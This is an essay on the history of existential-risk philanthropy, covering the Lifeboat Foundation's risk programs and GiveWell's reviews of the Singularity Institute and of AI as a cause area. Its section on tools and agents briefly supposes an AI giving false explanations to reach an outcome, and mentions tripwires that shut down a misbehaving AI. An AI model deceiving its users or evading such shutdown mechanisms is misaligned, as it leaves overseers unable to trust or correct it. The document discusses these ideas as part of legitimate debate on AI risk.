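The foundation's list of 15 programs had grown to 21 by September 2006, according to a press release that Singularity Blog (2006) reposted. The newest included programs to store seeds, preserve animal life, generate solar power in space, extend human life and copy people's personalities into computers. The foundation's first four programs did not include one on AI. Later that year, its AI program was still "in the works", along with one on particle accelerator accidents.

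The Lifeboat Foundation's clearest ranking of the dangers is in its FAQ. The FAQ is undated, but the foundation uses the old name "Singularity Institute" there, so it probably wrote those passages before 2013.

| Danger | When it might become serious | What the foundation supported |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered viruses and bacteria | Already dangerous | A $100 billion program to combat viruses |
| Nanotechnology | By 2020 or sooner | A worldwide defense modeled on the immune system, plus bunkers and space colonies |
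| Robotics and AI | As early as 2035 | The Singularity Institute's Friendly AI proposal |
| Nuclear weapons | No date | Faster removal of weapons from the former Soviet Union |
| Asteroids | No date | Telescope surveys and a test deflection by 2015 |
| Climate change | No date | Research such as monitoring glaciers with sensors |

The Lifeboat Foundation thus accepted the Singularity Institute's solution but not its priority. It called Friendly AI "our best solution" to the danger from robotics, but put biology and nanotechnology earlier. In the current introduction to its NanoShield program, the foundation likewise says that biological weapons and emerging diseases are probably the most immediate danger, and recommends its BioShield proposal as the response.

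Ordering dangers by date makes sense if the same people and money can move from one to the next, but it works badly if some solutions take much longer than others. Suppose a defense against engineered viruses takes 5 years to develop and Friendly AI takes 30. To be ready for AI by 2035, researchers would have had to start in 2005, even though other dangers were closer. The foundation's order also did not match its focus on extinction. It warned that an engineered virus might kill tens of millions of people or more, but that a war fought with nanotechnology might threaten everyone.

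Some of the foundation's dates have held up better than others. Molecular manufacturing, an advanced form of nanotechnology that it expected by about 2020, has still not arrived, while AI has advanced very quickly.

The foundation's general strategy was close to Bostrom's. It thought slowing dangerous technologies was usually impossible, so it wanted to speed up defenses against them. It made exceptions, such as opposing the online publication of the genetic recipe for the 1918 influenza virus. It also admitted that its proposed nanotechnology shield could be dangerous, because its owners might use it to oppress people, or a software bug might turn it against them.

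#### What the foundation did about AI

The foundation's AI program, AIShield, now has a long web page of the same name by Bach, Berleant, Potapov and other members of the advisory board. *AIShield* mentions MIRI by its current name and the growing concern of Elon Musk and others about AI, so parts of it are later than the FAQ, and it isn't evidence of what the foundation believed in 2006.

Bach and colleagues expect AI to greatly exceed human abilities within a few decades, and they think the first such system is unlikely to be friendly. Like Yudkowsky, they worry about goals that look harmless, since an AI told to eradicate malaria might do so by eradicating all mammals. They also believe that friendly AI could help with disease, hunger and energy supplies, and that far too little research has gone into preventing unintended harm.

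Their advice is less consistent. They recommend giving advanced AIs equal rights so that the AIs will be more inclined to respect human rights later, and even suggest treating farm animals better to set an example. But they also say it is a fallacy to expect an AI to have human emotions and drives. An AI without them might not reciprocate. In one passage they call unintended consequences the most important danger. Elsewhere they argue that growing public concern has reduced the danger of rogue AI, just as worry about the Y2K computer bug helped prevent a disaster in 2000. They say the main focus should now be on people who deliberately give AI harmful goals. Volunteers keep adding to the page, which may explain why it has more than one top priority.

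In April 2015 the Lifeboat Foundation announced its own AI project, a prototype chatbot to explain the risks and benefits of AI (Lifeboat Foundation, 2015). It hoped the work would also produce algorithms for later research on friendly AI. The announcement cited recent warnings by Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Musk and Steve Wozniak, and complained that most research on friendly AI "just produces papers" and did not interest the public. The chatbot was a working product, but explaining a danger is much easier than building an AI with safe goals. In January 2025 the foundation was still asking visitors to its home page for help to "begin the early steps in constructing an AIShield".

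The Lifeboat Foundation has since shifted its focus further toward AI. In December 2025 it gave its annual Guardian Award to the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, praising him for warning that AI would have a major effect on society within two years (Lifeboat Foundation, 2025).

### What a longer list can and cannot do

According to a later version of its Wikipedia article, the Lifeboat Foundation came to track many dozens of possible catastrophes, including the Sun burning out. The Sun has billions of years left, so people choosing what to work on this year don't need to weigh its death against engineered viruses.

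A very long list is still useful because it makes people less likely to overlook a danger that sounds strange. But Rees, who wanted a register of new risks, also wanted researchers to prune it. An organization that keeps all 21 programs and divides its effort equally gives each less than 5%. To give some programs more than others, it needs a way to decide which ones.

The Lifeboat Foundation lists its current programs alphabetically, so the order, with AIShield first and AsteroidShield second, is not a ranking. One of the twelve programs, the X-Risks Network, is meant to find "the most leveraged ways" to reduce existential risks. It would combine a map of arguments, a record of projects and a Bayesian network, a diagram used to calculate how the probability of one event depends on others. This is similar to Baum's integrated assessment and would face the same shortage of reliable estimates.

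In practice, the Lifeboat Foundation's work seems to have depended heavily on its volunteers' interests. It had 221 scientific advisers in October 2006 and now has more than 3,000 people on its advisory boards. A group that large can produce ideas on almost any danger, but most members have other jobs and no obligation to work on the danger that matters most.

Much of the Lifeboat Foundation's early activity was commentary on other people's work. In blog posts from 2007, including *NASA designs nuclear asteroid deflector*, contributors discussed NASA's plans, laser research at the University of Alabama and school closures during the 1918 influenza pandemic. They then reminded readers that the foundation had an asteroid shield or a BioShield project of its own. The AsteroidShield introduction still says that the report "will conclude with" solutions. The journalist Ashlee Vance found it unclear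 how far any of the foundation's projects had progressed.

The Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) announced an "ambitious effort" to protect the Earth from nanoweapons, but the fund's immediate goal was only to pay for one study by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. He had preliminary evidence that microscopic machines might not be able to copy themselves reliably enough at ordinary temperatures to consume the living world. If the study had confirmed this, the foundation could have given one of its most famous dangers lower priority and spent more time on the others.

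## How GiveWell judged the case for AI and for work across risks

Between 2010 and 2014 the charity evaluator GiveWell examined the case for focusing on AI and the case for working across many risks, and endorsed neither. It decided not to recommend the Singularity Institute, which put AI first, and it knew too little to say whether organizations with a broader focus were a better choice. GiveWell's judgment is a useful outside check because its staff had no prior commitment to working on any one risk. They had worked mainly on areas such as international aid, where they looked for strong evidence of results.

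Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, did most of its work on the Singularity Institute. In a June 2010 blog post from GiveWell (2010), he wrote that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors, but he planned to attend the Singularity Summit and learn more. The next year he interviewed the institute's staff. According to notes by Karnofsky (2011), one of the projects they described was a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet. GiveWell later started GiveWell Labs, a program that could consider any kind of charity, and GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute.

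### The review of May 2012

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) made three objections to the institute's argument and then set out his doubts about the organization. He posted the review on Less Wrong, a discussion site where the institute had many supporters. It became the site's most upvoted article, according to the LessWrong Wiki page *Holden Karnofsky*. GiveWell supported the decision not to recommend the institute, but the detailed arguments were Karnofsky's own.

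Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of the review and agreed that the criticisms were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing. That summer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) focused on whether AI needs goals of its own, and *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012) responded to the whole review.

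#### Friendly AI might fail anyway

Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built an AI it believed to be friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. The programmers might have expressed their values wrongly, or the values themselves might have unforeseen consequences. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a Less Wrong contributor, that cryptographers still make mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice. In Karnofsky's experience, complex plans usually fail if nobody can test and correct them along the way.

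Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something, since human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so. He added that a proof that an AI will keep its goals was never meant to guarantee safety, because most goals that programmers could prove stable would still lead the AI to kill everyone. Muehlhauser accepted that building a friendly AI would be very hard, but he thought that not trying was worse, because an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain.

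Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his 90% figure. Even a well-supported figure would not have settled the matter, because research that lowers the chance of disaster to 90% is enormously valuable if disaster is otherwise certain. The objection is much stronger if there is a safer way to build AI, as Karnofsky thought there was.

#### Tools and agents

Karnofsky objected that the institute assumed a superintelligence would be an agent, a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal and then carries them out. Most software is more like a tool. Google Maps compares possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the decision to the driver. It has no goal that tricking anyone would serve. He argued that a far more intelligent program could also calculate the best action and explain it, if its programmers left out the instruction to carry it out. People could then test its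 ideas safely, and might use it to design a friendly agent.

Yudkowsky replied that such a tool would have hidden dangers. A driver can check a route, but if a program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people cannot verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. If the programmers tell the program to give whatever explanation leads to a good outcome, it may give a false one. He concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same experts as building a safe agent. He also pointed out that plenty of software already acts without human approval, including stability control in cars and programs that trade shares within microseconds.

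Karnofsky then made his proposal more precise by applying it to AIXI, a mathematical design for a general-purpose AI. AIXI would print out its plan, and people would question it about the consequences before anyone acted on it. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can pursue only goals defined in terms of the data it receives. Nobody yet knew how to give it a goal about the outside world, so it could not represent the kind of goal Karnofsky had in mind.

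Muehlhauser's main point was that agents are powerful, so somebody will have an incentive to build one, and six careful teams cannot protect the world from a seventh that is careless. Karnofsky had anticipated this, arguing that a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent would probably ignore any theory of friendliness too, so the remedy was security measures to stop such people. This is a good answer, and it is close to Baum's view that society had to prevent people from building dangerous AI.

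Muehlhauser was right about the incentives. By December 2026, leading AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People also use them just to answer questions, so Karnofsky was right that very capable AI could work as a tool, but he was wrong to expect that it would usually stay one.

#### A long chain of assumptions

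Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's scenario required many things to be true at once. In particular, AI would have to make a sudden jump. Without that jump, increasingly capable specialized programs might change the world so much that earlier theories of friendliness became useless.

Karnofsky had already raised this in an exchange with Tallinn (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). Tallinn, who later co-founded the Cambridge centre, wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it misbehaved. He conceded that it was hard to judge the value of such tools so far in advance. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. In 2012 he thought it over 90% likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

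Muehlhauser denied that the case depended on a sudden jump. He reduced it to four claims:

1. Machines will eventually perform most tasks.
2. They will not necessarily do things people like.
3. People can do something to improve the odds.
4. They should do it now.

These claims are much broader than the scenario Karnofsky attacked, but a donor still has to accept all four. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%, which is far from certain but high enough to take seriously.

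Karnofsky's forecast has held up in one respect. Companies train today's leading systems on data, whereas much of the early work on friendliness assumed that developers would write out a system's goals as a formula. But the question of whether a system's goals are safe has become more important.

He gave less weight to some familiar objections. For example, he thought a hostile AI might prefer to negotiate, since people haven't wiped out mosquitoes despite being far more intelligent and wanting to be rid of them. He wrote that if doubts like this had been the only problems, he would have found the institute's scenario likely enough to justify investment.

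#### The organization

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was the right group for the job. It had few impressive endorsements and had published little for its size, and its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. He thought they believed they were unusually rational, and he saw no evidence that they were. The theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, also bothered him.

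Muehlhauser conceded in the discussion below the review that before September 2011 the institute had no strategic plan, no working donor database and poor bookkeeping. He said many of the remedies came straight from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits, and he blamed the delay in adopting them on "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money. When he began as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. By mid-2012 the institute had won judgments requiring two former employees to repay what they had stolen.

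But he defended the outreach work because a proper research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about AI risk. He and Yudkowsky also said that the institute existed to support experts on the whole problem of AI risk, whichever approach turned out to be best.

Karnofsky found the institute harder to recommend because its mission was so broad. Donors can judge a group with a narrow task by whether it completes the task, but a group with a broad task has to persuade them that its people are exceptional, and he was not persuaded. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to set money aside for better opportunities. Muehlhauser answered that reforming the institute would probably be easier than starting a new one. The institute gave up the Summit and the rationality training in 2013, which removed one of Karnofsky's complaints,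 whether or not his review was the reason.

### Whether a huge stake can make up for weak evidence

Some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Muehlhauser quoted a conservative estimate by Bostrom that the expected loss from an existential catastrophe is greater than the value of 10<sup>16</sup> lives. By that estimate, a donation with one chance in a trillion of preventing the loss would save 10,000 lives on average.

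Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless he gets a few dollars. However unlikely the threat is, the mugger can always name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011) that the mistake is to treat a rough guess as a measurement.

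He gave the example of a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. By that method, the new restaurant's score falls to 3.97 and the older one's only to 4.70.

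Karnofsky adjusted estimates about charities in a similar way. Suppose that the value of a donor's possible actions averages zero and typically varies by 1 unit in either direction. Someone then estimates that a particular action is worth *X*, but the estimate is so rough that it could easily be wrong by *X* as well. If both kinds of uncertainty follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the action's value is:

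*X* ÷ (*X*² + 1)

A claim of 1 is then adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so more extravagant claims should move the donor less. Better evidence reduces the adjustment. If a claim of 10 is likely to be wrong by only 1 unit, its adjusted value is 5.

The result depends heavily on the bell curve, which leaves almost no room for actions that are thousands of times better than usual. Karnofsky noted that the method also works with logarithms, which suit quantities that vary by large multiples. Suppose charities commonly differ by a factor of ten, and the estimate is commonly wrong by a factor of a thousand. A claim to do a trillion times as much good as usual then shrinks to a median estimate of about 16 times. Even after this large discount for weak evidence, the charity would be well worth funding, and a larger claim would produce a larger result.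 Karnofsky said he trusted his intuitions more than the formula.

Muehlhauser wrote that the probability of a large impact was "not tiny", and the institute's leaders did not defend the argument from tiny probabilities. The dispute then turned to who has to supply evidence for that probability. The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued in *Beware Pascal's Scams* that a low probability usually reflects poor information, unlike the known odds of a lottery. He wrote that inventing a half-plausible catastrophe does not oblige skeptics to disprove it or pay to prevent it. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* likewise recommends more hesitation when the reasoning behind an action is uncertain, even if the estimated probability is the same.

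A donor who demands the kind of evidence available for a vaccine will never fund work on an unprecedented danger, even if the danger is real. Donors can instead ask for evidence about the people doing the work. Karnofsky wanted endorsements from experts, clear answers to critics and achievements that outsiders could recognize. This standard was demanding, but a competent organization could meet it before any superintelligence existed.

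### Cowen and problems with a history

In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen told Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, that he agreed about the importance of humanity's long-run future but doubted the value of philosophical work on it and of speculation about future technology. He preferred more tractable problems with a historical record, such as innovation, international conflict, geopolitics and pandemics. He was also much more pessimistic than Beckstead about humanity's chances of surviving for millions of years.

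Researchers can study how past wars began and which measures slowed past epidemics, and check whether a new policy is working. But a preference for causes with this kind of evidence would have led a donor in 1935 to ignore nuclear weapons. That preference is most useful for choosing among familiar dangers, and gives little guidance on how much to spend looking for new ones.

Cowen's list is also closer to the all-hazards organizations' agenda than to the Singularity Institute's. For example, it includes reducing international conflict, which overlaps with Baum's goal of goodwill between nations.

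### Advice to a donor in November 2013

Shulman and Beckstead took speculative risks more seriously than Cowen did, but they did not tell donors to put AI first. An anonymous philanthropist had asked what they would do with unlimited money. Beckstead and Shulman (2013), in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy*, answered that they would compare a wide range of causes by their effects on humanity's very long-term future. They would begin by investigating five:

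- looser immigration rules in rich countries
- organizations that help people give effectively
- better methods of forecasting
- global catastrophic risks
- improvements in how scientists do and report research

AI appeared only within the fourth cause, next to advanced biological weapons, as a new technology that might pose some of the greatest risks. Beckstead and Shulman called this "an unusual view we take seriously". Their examples of useful work included tracking asteroids, making food from cellulose, monitoring disease and limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but nothing specifically about making AI safe.

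Shulman was more definite in the discussion that followed. He cited a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Their answers, taken literally, would make AI the largest existential risk, but he warned that expert opinion on such questions was not very reliable and that some respondents might have counted lesser harms.

His advice to the donor is compatible with his view of the risk. The five causes were places to learn more, and he and Beckstead expected to revise the list. They also thought that better forecasting and better use of scientific knowledge would help people deal with many future challenges, including AI. For that reason, work across risks had a prominent place in his recommendations, even though he ranked AI as the largest existential risk.

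Shulman thought GiveWell's staff gave less weight than he did to the long-term future. Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) published emails from early 2014 in which Karnofsky admitted that GiveWell had been "tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the subject, because he found his view hard to express.

### The review of February 2014

GiveWell's short survey of the field, which Open Philanthropy now publishes, drew mainly on the Shulman and Baum interviews. GiveWell found no reliable estimate of the total risk and made only a rough calculation for natural catastrophes. The Earth has had five mass extinctions in about 540 million years, or roughly one every 100 million years, which suggests a chance of about one in a million per century. GiveWell thought this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. It guessed, with very limited confidence, that new technology posed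 a considerably greater risk.

GiveWell was equally cautious about organizations working on catastrophic risks in general. It favored neither this work nor work on particular risks, though it felt it understood somewhat better what a donor could achieve on a particular risk. It did not know how far additional money would reduce the danger, and it did not understand the organizations' track records well.

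GiveWell therefore did not endorse the all-hazards organizations either, even though both interviewees worked for one. But Karnofsky had read a great deal of the Singularity Institute's work and argued with its supporters for years before deciding against it, whereas GiveWell called its survey of the field "rather cursory". It had not yet evaluated the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the others in comparable depth, so the lack of an endorsement was not a rejection.

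Karnofsky still thought the field was promising. According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, he considered many arguments for working on catastrophic risks "right for the wrong reasons". He thought their supporters relied too much on the enormous stakes and had not properly checked whether other people were neglecting the risks. In a January 2014 conversation (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks and saw no sharp line between them and existential risks. This weakened the case for treating AI as special, because its lead over nuclear war in the Oxford survey came entirely from the question about extinction.

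### From third place to a main focus

Later in 2014 GiveWell published a provisional ranking, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, in which Berger (2014) judged each risk by its importance, how much other people were already doing about it and how much a donor could achieve. He rated catastrophic risks high on the first two criteria and low on the third, because a donor would struggle to know whether the work was making any difference.

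Berger passed over some obvious candidates because other donors already funded work on them. American philanthropists were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that received even $10 million a year from philanthropy. He left out nuclear weapons even though he thought they had as much potential for extreme harm as his top choices.

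| Berger's order | Main reason | Existing support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biosecurity | Pandemics are a threat now, and biotechnology could make them worse | About $5 billion from the US government in 2012, but little from foundations |
| 2. Geoengineering research and governance | A cheap, fast response to severe warming might be needed, but could cause conflict | About $10 million a year worldwide |
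| 3. AI | Machines might outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks in the coming decades | No estimate |

The Skoll Global Threats Fund was the only American foundation Berger knew of that worked on biosecurity. Its work on pandemics matched GiveWell's first preference, but GiveWell considered the fund's largest cause, climate change, too crowded to list, except for geoengineering.

Berger was least sure about AI. He normally deferred to experts, and most AI researchers did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems. But he had found no rigorous public assessment by credible researchers that justified this lack of concern. He thought it could be worth paying for one even if it concluded that the AI researchers were right. If GiveWell took up AI, he expected it to spend less on it than on the other two areas.

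In an added note, Karnofsky said he found AI substantially more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes were large enough to justify work "even at a relatively low probability of having impact". The argument he had rejected in 2012 was similar but relied on a tiny probability. He also thought the problem was neglected, since as far as he could tell, no well-funded, full-time group was preparing for advanced AI with substantial help from mainstream computer scientists. He suspected that people were doing little because they had overlooked the problem, not because they had good reason for confidence. If further investigation confirmed this, he hoped to make AI a priority.

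His change of mind was smaller than it looks, because in the 2012 review he had called existential risk a promising cause while rejecting the Singularity Institute and its methods. By 2014 he was more hopeful about AI work in particular, but he wanted it to include mainstream computer scientists, whose involvement the institute had largely lacked.

By August 2015, the Open Philanthropy Project, the successor to GiveWell Labs, was working to reduce several risks, including AI. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) listed AI with pandemics, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. GiveWell said a major reason for the program was that a severe enough catastrophe might permanently worsen the course of civilization or even cause extinction. That reason applied to all four risks, so it does not explain why AI later became a higher priority relative to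 the others.

In Beckstead and Wiblin (2018), *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat (2018)*, interviewer Rob Wiblin observed that there had been a distinct movement since 2012 toward existential risk and the long-term future, although few of the arguments were new. New arguments may therefore not have been the main cause of this movement. This fits Karnofsky's note, in which he relied more on a judgment about who was working on the problem than on any new theory of AI.

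Open Philanthropy later became independent of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2025 its focus areas for catastrophic risk were advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemics, forecasting, and building the field as a whole. Geoengineering, Berger's second choice, was no longer among them. Karnofsky served as its chief executive and then took a leave of absence to work on AI safety, according to LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky*.
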